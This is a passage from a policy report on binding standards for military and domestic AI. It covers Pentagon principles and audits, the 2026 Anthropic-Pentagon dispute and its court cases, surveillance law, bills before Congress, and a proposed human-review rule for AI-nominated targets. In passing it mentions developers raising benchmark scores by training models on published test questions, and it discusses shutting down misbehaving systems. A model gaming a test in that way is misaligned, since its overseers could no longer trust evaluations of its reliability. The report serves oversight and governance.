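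Standards can keep up with AI if they regulate the company instead of the model. EN 18286 will probably remain usable for several generations of AI because it covers a developer's procedures, and the Code of Practice takes much the same approach. But the less directly a rule addresses the model's behaviour, the weaker a clean audit is as evidence that the model is safe.

The other difficulty is measurement, because researchers still disagree about what to measure for qualities such as fairness or robustness. By contrast, anyone can check whether a website certificate lasts longer than the rules allow, and a plant owner can calculate the temperature its equipment must withstand. Under the Commission's checklist, harmonised standards should be similarly precise, with reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices.

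Publishing an AI test can also make it useless, because developers can train a model on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and raise its score without making it more reliable in practice. Open competitions strengthened encryption because designers could not pass by memorising the attacks. An inspector can keep the AI test questions secret, but outsiders then have to take the inspector's word that the test was fair.

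## Who sets the limits on military and domestic AI use today?

The EU's AI Act leaves military systems to national governments. In the United States, the law of war and the Constitution apply to AI as they do to any other tool, but most of the rules written specifically for military AI are policies that officials can change. Suppliers have tried to add their own limits through contracts. Domestic surveillance and policing face more legal constraints than military uses do, although several of the offices that watch for abuses have lost members or staff.

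### Principles from an advisory board

In 2018 the Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board, an outside committee that advises its leaders, to propose ethical principles for AI. The board consisted of 16 technologists, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Innovation Board Proposes Key AI Ethics Principles*. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it (Klare, 2019, *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*).

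Only the Defense Innovation Board's members voted, but they consulted other people for 15 months. The board's *AI Principles* describes two public listening sessions, three expert roundtables and almost 200 pages of public comments. More than 100 experts contributed, including AI researchers, retired generals, human rights lawyers and arms control activists. The board also held a classified session to test its draft against intelligence about possible uses of AI in war.

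On 31 October 2019 the board approved five principles at a public meeting:

- **Responsible.** People exercise appropriate judgment and remain responsible for what AI systems do.
- **Equitable.** The department takes deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would harm people.
- **Traceable.** Technical experts understand how a system works and can audit its methods and data.
- **Reliable.** Each system has a defined use, and the department tests it for that use throughout its life.
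- **Governable.** A system can detect and avoid unintended harm, and people or software can shut it down if it misbehaves.

The Pentagon adopted the principles in February 2020, after softening some of the wording. The board had asked it to "avoid" unintended bias, but the Pentagon promised only to "minimize" it. It kept the requirement that a system behaving in unintended ways can be deactivated, but dropped the board's specific mention of behaviour that escalates a conflict.

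The process took less than two years, partly because the board left the technical work for later. Its 12 recommendations included reliability benchmarks, better testing methods and a senior committee to check that projects followed the principles.

### What auditors found in 2026

The Pentagon turned the principles into six "tenets" in 2021 and a plan with 64 lines of work in 2022. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed this work in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. According to the review, the Pentagon's chief AI office issues guidance and oversees the effort, while the armed services and defence agencies carry it out.

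GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects, some of which identify targets or process surveillance data. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the responsible AI tenets. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

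Ten projects out of the 378 AI uses the department had reported are too few to give a rate of compliance, and some were at an early stage. The answers are still useful evidence, because the officials were describing their own projects and had little reason to exaggerate the failings. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets are "a memo", not a formal department instruction.

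Few staff were in place to help the project teams. The division that promotes responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. The council that coordinates the work has no charter and did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the news site Bot Mutiny's summary of the GAO report. Officials from four parts of the department said the council could have helped with problems they had during that gap.

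The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and deal with the staff shortage. It had done neither by 22 October.

### Thirty days to deploy a new model

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon as Secretary of War, issued a strategy that makes speed the priority. The Department of War (2026) wants the latest AI models in use within 30 days of public release, and tells officials to treat this as a primary criterion when buying models. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

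The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, including those on testing, certification and contracting. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth says the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences." The strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers or consult anyone outside the department.

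Hegseth's argument is reasonable, because soldiers with outdated software may be at a disadvantage and some of the old approvals took months without making anyone safer. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the strategy in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), agree that many barriers should have been removed long ago, but they object that the Pentagon has not built enough capacity to test what it deploys. General-purpose models do many tasks and change often, so testing them once is not enough, and operators may trust a fluent answer too much. The department also missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects.

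The Pentagon's reporting structure makes a waiver easier to obtain. In August 2025 the department moved its chief AI office, which oversees responsible AI, under the chief technology officer, Emil Michael. The strategy also put the Barrier Removal Board under Michael, so he supervises both the staff who promote the safeguards and the board that can waive them.

### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump extended this approach to the intelligence agencies on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. Companies also cannot make significant changes to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate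 these policies, but can grant waivers of up to a year.

The memorandum's safeguards require AI systems to be reliable and controllable, keep commanders accountable, and bar agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities." The surveillance restriction adds little to existing law, because it permits any surveillance that is lawful and that officials have authorised. The Electronic Privacy Information Center calls the commitment to civil liberties "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

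Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office responsible for making sure AI is safe to use and directs no money to the work. They are right about the money but slightly overstate the lack of responsibility, since the memorandum gives the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security.

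Those methods may become the closest thing the United States has to technical standards for military AI. The memorandum gives companies and civil society no role in writing them, and some of the methods may stay classified. Outsiders would then have to trust the NSA's judgment, as they once did with Dual_EC_DRBG.

### Why it matters whether a rule is law

If a committee of companies, officers and rights groups wrote an excellent test for software that identifies targets, and the Pentagon adopted it as policy, the Barrier Removal Board could waive the test for any project at its next meeting. The board could not waive the test if Congress had required it by statute.

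A new president can also remove a policy entirely. The June memorandum rescinded President Biden's October 2024 memorandum and its guidance. That guidance had prohibited certain uses of AI, such as removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Congress put a similar principle on nuclear weapons into a defence law in December 2024, and a president cannot repeal that law by memorandum.

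The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is also open to change. It requires weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most new weapons that select and attack targets on their own need approval from senior officials, but the directive does not ban them. The June memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that.

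Frequent reviews suit a fast-changing technology, and officers generally follow directives. But outsiders cannot enforce those directives. Like most such documents, the June memorandum states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court. In contrast, the Center for Democracy and Technology could make a regulator defend its wiretapping rules in court because Congress had written a provision for such challenges into the law.

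### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's Claude was the first advanced commercial model that the Pentagon allowed on its most highly classified networks. The company accepted most military uses but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI.

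The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Officials said they had no plans for either of the uses Anthropic refused, and that existing law and policy dealt with both. They objected to a supplier making the decision, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. A commander also needs to know that a tool will work in an emergency, and since a term such as "mass surveillance" has no settled definition, a company might object halfway through an operation.

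Anthropic also had good reasons for its position. Companies are normally free to decide what they sell, and a developer may know better than its customer where a model fails. A promise to stay within the law protects people less if the law has gaps, or if the main restriction is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite.

The talks collapsed on 27 February 2026. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would label the company a supply chain risk, a measure designed mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. The armed forces could not switch immediately. The campaign against Iran began the next day, and Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used Claude, through a Palantir targeting system, to help generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

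### What rival suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The contract allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons.

The published terms were narrower than that summary. The weapons clause applied only where law, regulation or department policy already required human control. OpenAI argued that the contract referred to those rules as they stood when it was signed, so a later policy change would not loosen the contract. After public criticism, the two sides added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using personal data bought from brokers. OpenAI also planned to run its models only on cloud servers, using its own safety software and involving its security-cleared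 staff.

These terms suggest that the Pentagon would accept some written limits if they followed existing law and left the final decision with the government. Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to lawful use of its models without publishing comparable restrictions. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of companies cleared to supply advanced models to its most secret networks from one to eight.

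### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company sued in two courts. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic. Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) that Lin called the designation "unlawful retaliation". Lin found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it and had no articulable reason to think the company would sabotage its model.

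Lin's order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. But the government could not order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or tell military contractors to end unrelated business with it, according to the newsletter Popular AI's account of the ruling, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026).

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, and rejected Anthropic's free speech claim.

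Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The judges disagreed about whether a supplier that openly refuses some uses of its product poses the same kind of risk as one that might secretly sabotage it.

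On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. These cases give his prediction some support, but the sample is small.

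### What a contract leaves open

A contract settles what one supplier will provide and how one customer may use it. If they disagree, the supplier can decline to sell and the customer can buy elsewhere. Lin's ruling protects the supplier's ability to decline, while the appeals court's decision increases what the supplier stands to lose by refusing.

Neither ruling decided whether the armed forces may use AI for fully autonomous weapons or for analysing Americans' data in bulk. Anthropic's refusal had more effect on who supplied the Pentagon than on what it could do. The June memorandum also allows agencies to adapt open-source models, which they can use without a developer's continuing permission.

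Compliance is also hard to check and enforce. A supplier may be unable to see how a customer uses its model on a classified network. The people under surveillance may never learn of a breach, and because they are not parties to the contract, they would usually have no right to sue over it. If a supplier discovered a breach, its strongest response would be to cut off the service, which the June memorandum directs agencies to prevent.

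### What counts as lawful surveillance

"Any lawful use" is only as restrictive as the law. The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for a search. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 usually requires agencies to get a special court's approval before wiretapping someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 keeps federal troops out of most domestic policing.

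These laws restrict how the government collects information more tightly than how it uses that information later. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. But federal agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without a warrant, reasoning that the ruling does not cover purchases. The House of Representatives passed a bill to stop these purchases in April 2024, but the Senate did not pass it.

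AI makes the gap more serious because it can combine records of millions of people's movements, purchases and social media posts into individual profiles at little cost. Analysts could never read that much material themselves. An agency could acquire every record lawfully and still conduct what most people would call mass surveillance. The Pentagon and Anthropic could therefore both oppose illegal surveillance and still disagree about what Claude should be allowed to do.

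### Budget-office rules and weakened overseers

OMB, the White House budget office, has written the main rules for civilian agencies' own use of AI. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, covers "high-impact" AI, which includes many police uses, such as facial recognition in public places. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them and train their operators. They had a year to bring each system into compliance or stop using it.

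An agency's own chief AI officer can waive these requirements, but the agency must report waivers to OMB and publish a summary. The rules exempt national security systems, for which the June memorandum ordered a separate policy. That policy should match the civilian rules only "to the extent appropriate." Agencies also publish yearly lists of their AI uses, but the Defense Department does not have to, as GAO noted in a review of generative AI.

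Federal agencies already use AI for tasks such as facial recognition at airports, but they vary in how well they can check what they buy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) found that the agencies GAO spoke to did not regularly collect and share lessons from their AI purchases. Some officials had trouble finding data scientists to evaluate contractors' proposals.

Several independent checks have weakened since 2025:

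- The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programmes. In January 2025 President Trump removed three of its members, which left one member and no quorum to start new projects.
- The president also dismissed about 17 inspectors general that month, including the Pentagon's. These officials investigate abuses inside their own departments.
- In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security moved to dismiss nearly all the staff of its civil rights office, which investigated complaints about the department.

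Courts can still stop unlawful surveillance, but a person who sues must usually show that the surveillance affected them, which is difficult when the programme is secret. The statutes remain in force, but the government has fewer people whose job is to find breaches.

### Local rules for police

No federal statute specifically governs police use of facial recognition, so the rules depend on the state or city. Detroit's are among the strictest. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to security footage. Under a 2024 settlement, the city's police cannot arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition result, and a court can enforce the agreement.

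New Orleans shows how a local rule can fail. A 2022 ordinance let police use facial recognition only to look for specific suspects in serious crimes, and required reports to the city council. In 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that officers had received automatic alerts for two years from a private camera network that scanned passers-by for wanted people. The police had not disclosed these uses in their reports, and the council had not discovered them on its own. The department paused the alerts shortly before the story appeared.

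Detroit and New Orleans each got a binding rule only after public controversy. A plaintiff can enforce Detroit's rule in court, while New Orleans relied on the police to report their own conduct, as some voluntary bodies rely on their members to do.

### What Congress has written into defence law

Congress usually sets military policy through the annual defence authorisation act. Recent acts have mostly required the Pentagon to report information to Congress. One law requires it to tell Congress within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09, and another requires regular reports until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Congress can then object, but the Pentagon does not need its permission to change the directive or to approve and deploy the weapons.

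Both committee versions of the 2026 act went somewhat further. According to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, they required the department to develop rules for governing AI and set up teams to oversee and assess models. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive requirements of this kind, which gives them one clear advantage over the 2020 principles.

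The House and Senate defense authorization bills for fiscal 2027 were out of committee by July 2026. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes them as efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The House version was friendlier to industry, while the Senate version had many more reporting requirements and limited some officials' travel until they met set objectives. The travel limits are modest, but they penalize the officials responsible, whereas no one faces a set consequence for failing to follow the AI tenets.

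### Talks between governments

The broadest international text specifically on military AI is also voluntary. Governments have held three summits on the responsible use of military AI, in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Companies, academics and campaigners attended, but only states could endorse the results.

Support has fallen as the texts have become more specific. About 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed the Seoul document. At A Coruña, 35 of the about 80 states present endorsed a text that affirmed human responsibility for AI weapons and called for risk assessments, testing and clear chains of command. The United States and China did not endorse it. The text sets up no inspections or penalties, so the states that refused were probably unwilling to accept even a political commitment.

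Talks on a treaty to limit autonomous weapons have moved slowly. States have held them since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The leading proposal would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used within the law of war and regulate the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long they operate. In September 2025, 42 states said the draft text was good enough to begin negotiations.

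The convention's members decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto. A diplomat can block a treaty without giving a technical reason, unlike an objector in the IETF. The expert group's mandate ran until the convention's review conference in November 2026, where any decision to start negotiations also required consensus. Campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross can speak at the talks but have no part in the decision.

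The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so a few states cannot block a resolution. In December 2024 it backed further talks on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia voted against, and the United States joined it in opposing a similar resolution a year later. Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and a treaty would bind only those that joined. A treaty might still influence other states, as the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines did for years, but it would not directly limit the countries with the most advanced military AI.

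Companies have a larger role in UNIDIR's voluntary framework, and governments could write its guidelines into contracts once they are finished. In the United States, this is unlikely for any guideline that restricts customers, because the Pentagon's policy is "any lawful use". An American supplier that refused a lawful military use because of such a guideline could end up in the same position as Anthropic.

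## Which design features would carry over to binding AI standards?

A binding American rule on military AI would need a law behind it, because the Pentagon can waive its own policies and a supplier that insists on stricter terms can lose its contracts. Such a law could contain ten features drawn from the older standards bodies. Each feature worked under particular conditions, several of which do not hold for the armed forces.

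| Feature | Best supporting case | What made it work there | Military AI | Domestic AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory backstop with power to reject | Electricity reliability | The regulator owns no power plants | Weak: the Pentagon would judge its own rules | Good, with a regulator outside the agencies |
| Procurement terms | Armed contractors | The buyer wanted the rule | Good for software, weak for officers' conduct | Good for federal agencies; police need grant conditions |
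| Deadline with a default rule | Grid standards | NERC's board could act without the voters | Good, if Congress writes the default in advance | Good: the default can be a ban |
| Balanced seats, with funded and cleared public-interest members | Armed contractors' association | Each group had enough votes to block a decision | Partial: the government controls clearances | Good |
| Published drafts with a classified annex | Grid's physical security standard | The rule made sense without the secret details | Partial | Good: less needs to stay secret |
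| Open technical attack | AES | Researchers had the whole design | Partial: outsiders need stand-in data | Partial, for the same reason |
| Petition and court review | Wiretapping | Any person could challenge a public text | Weak | Good for rules, weaker for secret programmes |
| Protection from dismissal | ICANN's board | No single government could remove members | Weak | Partial |
| Reported waivers | Freeze protection for power plants | The regulator receives regular counts | Good, through Congress | Good, in public |
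| Expiry dates | ICANN's emergency privacy rule | A one-year limit forced negotiators to agree | Good for waivers, bad for rules | Good for waivers, bad for rules |

### Approval and contracts

FERC is somewhat independent of the companies that must follow the reliability standards it judges, whereas the Pentagon would both judge and use a standard for military AI. The Pentagon's most independent judge is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a post Congress created in 1983 to check whether major weapons work before they go into full production. The director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. But the president can dismiss the director, and Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half in May 2025. If Congress gave the director power to reject a standard, it would also have to guarantee enough staff to use that power.

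Contracts are easier to carry over, especially now that the Pentagon has eight suppliers of advanced models and can more easily drop one. A contract can require a company to build its software in a certain way, but requiring an officer to use it properly takes a statute or a military order. Testing capacity is another limit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an assessment requirement "binds in proportion to" the capacity of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

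### Deadlines and expiry dates

A deadline works best when missing it hurts whoever caused the delay. If a rule for domestic AI is late, the default could be a ban on use until the rule is ready. Civilian agencies already face something similar, since the White House budget office told them to bring high-impact systems into compliance or stop using them. A ban would be less credible for the armed forces, because Congress would probably lift it in a war. A better default for them would be a simple rule that Congress has written in advance.

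Expiry dates suit exceptions and emergency orders. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most capable AI models, would let the commerce secretary restrict a dangerous model for 45 days on preliminary evidence and 90 days after a full finding, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Renewing the longer order would require fresh evidence. For the safety rule itself, a fixed review date is safer than an expiry date, because anyone who disliked an expiring rule could wait for it to lapse.

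### Members the government cannot easily remove

U.S. Senator Mark Warner's proposed *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would create a mixed board for AI risks. NIST, the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the federal cybersecurity agency and the NSA would each choose at least one member. The commerce secretary would add outside experts, some from AI developers and some independent of them. The government would sponsor all members for top-secret clearances. Members would have to disclose their financial ties publicly and abstain from votes that would benefit their employers.

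The bill reserves no seats for rights groups. It also removes any member who fails to get a security clearance, so the government could exclude a critic by denying the clearance. The replacement would come from the same category of expert only where practicable, and the rest of the board would have to approve the choice. A stronger version would let each group choose its own members and require officials to explain to Congress why they denied a clearance.

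Outsiders with security clearances already take part in US surveillance cases. Since 2015 the court that approves intelligence wiretaps has had a panel of outside experts whom it can ask to argue for privacy in secret proceedings. Public-interest members of a standards body would also need to be paid, since the work could take months and few campaign groups could afford to fund it.

Legal protection from dismissal has become less dependable. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Congress could not protect the sole head of a consumer finance agency from removal by the president. In May 2025 it let President Trump remove members of two employment boards while their lawsuits continued. Members whom the government does not appoint are harder to remove, but officials can still sideline them by not calling meetings, as they did with the export-control committees. H.R. 8284, the export-control bill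 in the U.S. House, would require those committees to meet at least every 120 days and publish their membership and schedules.

### What outsiders can check

A military AI standard could have a public text and keep sensitive details separate, as the power grid's physical security standard does. The pass marks and test data could go in a classified annex. The annex should not contain exceptions to the public text, because the public text would then mislead readers about what the armed forces may do.

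Publishing a draft also achieves little if nobody can tell what happened to the comments. Afina and Persi Paoli (2025) found in *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* that organisers of open calls for views on military AI disclose too little about how submissions shape the results. Some technical experts never hear of the calls, and organisations in poorer countries often lack the capacity to respond. Drafters should therefore publish an answer to each main objection, and outside groups should receive public money to help them take part.

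Outside researchers could attack AES because they had the whole design, but they can't be given the Pentagon's targeting data. They could attack a stand-in for a targeting system, built with invented data, while cleared testers attack the real system. The results would be less certain than for AES, because a model that behaves well on invented data may fail on real data.

Courts are reluctant to second-guess military operations, and a foreigner harmed by a strike rarely has a way to sue. Congress could still let anyone petition against the public rule, as it did for wiretapping, and require a written answer. Reports on waivers would need to go to someone who can respond to them. For military waivers, the armed services committees are the best candidates, since they see classified material and help set the Pentagon's budget.

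### A worked example: reviewing AI-nominated targets

Congress could require a named person to review each target that an AI system nominates, and to record the decision, before anyone attacks it. Senator Adam Schiff has introduced a bill on AI in lethal strikes, the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act. It would establish guardrails and oversight for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and for AI surveillance systems, according to UPI's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI*.

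Reviewing each target individually is possible at recent speeds. At ten minutes per review, the roughly 1,000 targets from the first day of the Iran campaign would have taken 167 hours, which 14 people could cover in 12-hour shifts. Kane and Chaudhry cite a book reporting that the Pentagon's Maven targeting programme has since reached 5,000 targets in a day. Reviewing that many would take about 70 people.

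A signature alone would not prove that anyone had looked at the evidence. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that officers spent about 20 seconds on each target from an AI system called Lavender, an account the Israeli military disputed.

#### Drafting and testing

A panel of twelve could write the technical standard: four officers or military lawyers, four engineers from suppliers, and four independent experts on the law of war, civilian harm or human error. A draft would need eight votes, including two from each group, as in the armed contractors' association.

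The standard would require the record to include the reviewer's name, the evidence they opened and its age, the expected harm to civilians, and the reason for the decision. It would also forbid approving targets in batches.

To test compliance, inspectors would plant false targets in an exercise and count how many the reviewers caught. If reviewers caught all *n* false targets, inspectors could be 95% confident that the true miss rate was below *p*, where:

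(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Reviewers would have to catch 59 out of 59 planted errors to show a miss rate below 5%, and 299 out of 299 to show one below 1%. These numbers assume that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones and that one miss does not make another more likely. Inspectors would also have to count the valid targets that reviewers rejected, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

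The duty, the contents of the record and the test method would be public. The pass marks, the examples of false targets and the intelligence sources would stay secret, because an enemy could use them to disguise a real target or create a false one.

#### Approval and contracts for the review rule

The test director would have 60 days to approve, amend or return the panel's draft, and would give the armed services committees written reasons. If either the panel or the director missed a deadline, the statute would by default require two people to review each target separately. These reviews would be slow enough to give the armed forces a reason to finish the standard. Rights groups might prefer the default and block a draft to keep it, so the director would need the power to adopt a text when the panel could not agree.

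Pentagon contracts would then require targeting software to hold back each target until a reviewer had opened the evidence and recorded a decision. They would also require a log that nobody could alter unnoticed, and suppliers would have to pass both terms on to subcontractors. A general order would bind the officers, because disobeying one is a crime under military law. The supplier could not veto a strike, because the software would enforce the government's own rule.

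#### Inspection and emergencies

The test office would inspect the software before deployment. Afterwards, the Pentagon's inspector general would compare a random sample of records with the underlying evidence. The Iran campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, according to Pentagon figures cited by Kane and Chaudhry. If AI had nominated all of them, a sample of about 400 would have been enough to estimate the share of faulty records to within five percentage points. Inspectors would also compare the log with records of weapons fired to find unlogged strikes.

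If the review system failed during an attack, a senior commander could suspend the rule for 72 hours. The commander would have to sign the waiver and notify the armed services committees within 48 hours, the War Powers Resolution's deadline for reporting new hostilities. The secretary could extend the waiver to a maximum of 30 days. Reviewers would examine the affected strikes afterwards, and the Pentagon would publish a yearly count of waivers. The rule would not cover systems that shoot down incoming missiles, because there is no time for individual review.

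### Could a standards body keep up with a 30-day target?

The Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days of release. Even the fastest of these earlier standards took three times as long.

| Standard or code | Time taken | Number of 30-day periods |
|---|---|---|
| Grid's physical security standard | 90 days | 3 |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Just over 9 months | 9 |
| PSC.1 for armed contractors | About 11 months | 11 |
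| US wiretapping standard | Nearly 3 years | About 35 |
| EU quality management standard for AI | 3 years 5 months | 42 |
| AES | 4 years 2 months | 51 |

Since no committee could write a new standard for every model, the committee would write one standard on human review for all models, and the test office would repeat the exercise with each new one.

The exercise could fit into 30 days. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so inspectors should plant false targets sparingly. If one target in every 20 were false, a test with 299 false targets would require 5,980 reviews. At ten minutes per review, 14 people working 12-hour shifts could finish in six days. The Pentagon would also need to have trained testers and realistic data ready before the model arrived.

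Writing the first version in less than a year would be ambitious. Ninety days was enough for the grid standard, but that was a narrow rule ordered by a regulator. The July FRONTIER Act allowed 180 days for each of its three main sets of rules. If the panel took longer than a year, the statute's default would apply until the panel finished.

### What changes for citizens' data

A domestic rule could require a judge's approval before an agency uses AI to combine an American's location, purchases and messages into one profile. It would restrict the analysis itself, whether the agency collected the data or bought it from a broker.

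Much less of this rule would need to stay secret. An agency has reason to hide the name of a suspect or an informant, but not its interpretation of the law. Before 2013 the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under a court's secret interpretation of a public statute. A classified annex that redefined "profile" or "approval" could do the same damage by hiding what the rule allows.

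The drafting panel would need police, data specialists and rights groups. Intelligence agencies could advise it, but a regulator outside them should approve the text. If the regulator missed its deadline, agencies would have to wait to use the software. That default is more practical here than in a war, because agencies could keep investigating with older methods.

Compliance tests would also differ. The software would attach a court order to every search that needed one, and inspectors would check that the search stayed within the order. Inspectors could also add records of invented people to the database. If the system produced a profile of one of these people, they would know that somebody had searched without a valid order.

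An emergency waiver could follow the law on intelligence wiretaps, which lets the attorney general approve surveillance immediately but requires an application to the court within seven days. If the judge refused, the agency would have to delete the profile.

People in the United States also have a better chance of going to court than people in a foreign war zone, provided they learn about the surveillance. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by Amnesty International and others because they could not show that the government was intercepting their communications or was certain to do so. Congress could require agencies to notify people after an investigation ends, unless a judge agrees to a delay. It could also let rights groups petition against the rule itself without having to prove that the government had watched any particular person.

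### Objections to a mixed body

In this design, the panel writes a procedure and a test, and commanders still choose targets. Many officers would object that private members cannot share military command, but that objection would hold only if the panel approved individual strikes or could stop an operation. Congress can require a particular form of review because the Constitution gives it power to make rules for the armed forces. Votes for suppliers' employees are harder to justify, because their employers would profit from an easy test. The director's power to amend the text offers some protection against this.

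An American standard would not bind rivals, and a country that skipped human review might attack faster. But the United States already follows the law of war whether or not its enemies do, and catching false targets also saves weapons. The size of the disadvantage depends on how much time the review takes, which exercises can measure. Allies might adopt the same test. Afina and Persi Paoli report that more than 50 states have endorsed a US-led declaration on military AI, which has working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight. The declaration is voluntary, so it would not remove the disadvantage against a determined rival.

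Secrecy is a more serious problem because the public could not check the pass marks or most of the records, and a cleared member who discovered a false report could tell only inspectors or Congress. Dual_EC_DRBG shows how long a flaw can last when outsiders have to trust an intelligence agency. Cleared public-interest members would reduce that dependence but not remove it. Under this design, the public would have less assurance about military AI than it has about an encryption standard, and Congress should not present the two as equivalent.

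Private rule-making also raises constitutional doubts. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a scheme in which coal producers proposed prices and a government commission decided. The Court applied similar reasoning in 2025, when it let the FCC use a private company to help run a telephone subsidy because the FCC kept the final decision.

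The official who approves an AI standard should be able to change it as well as reject it. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against a private horse-racing authority partly because its government supervisor could not change the authority's rules on policy grounds. Congress gave the supervisor that power a few weeks later. The same concern about private rulemaking is a reason to have a rule written by Congress apply by default, so that a private panel's draft never becomes law automatically.

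Another objection is that legislators should settle questions of value before technicians write the details. The years of dispute over "call-identifying information" in the wiretapping law support this. Congress itself should decide whether a person must review every target, or whether an agency needs a warrant to profile a citizen.

Some value judgements come up only when drafting begins, such as how many false targets reviewers should be allowed to miss. No technical argument can show that a 1% miss rate is acceptable. The panel could estimate how much time and how many lives would be lost under different limits, but an accountable official should choose the limit and explain the choice to Congress.

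### What the bills in Congress would do

By early December 2026, Congress had three major bills on the most capable AI models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
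| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Approach | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards and power to block release |

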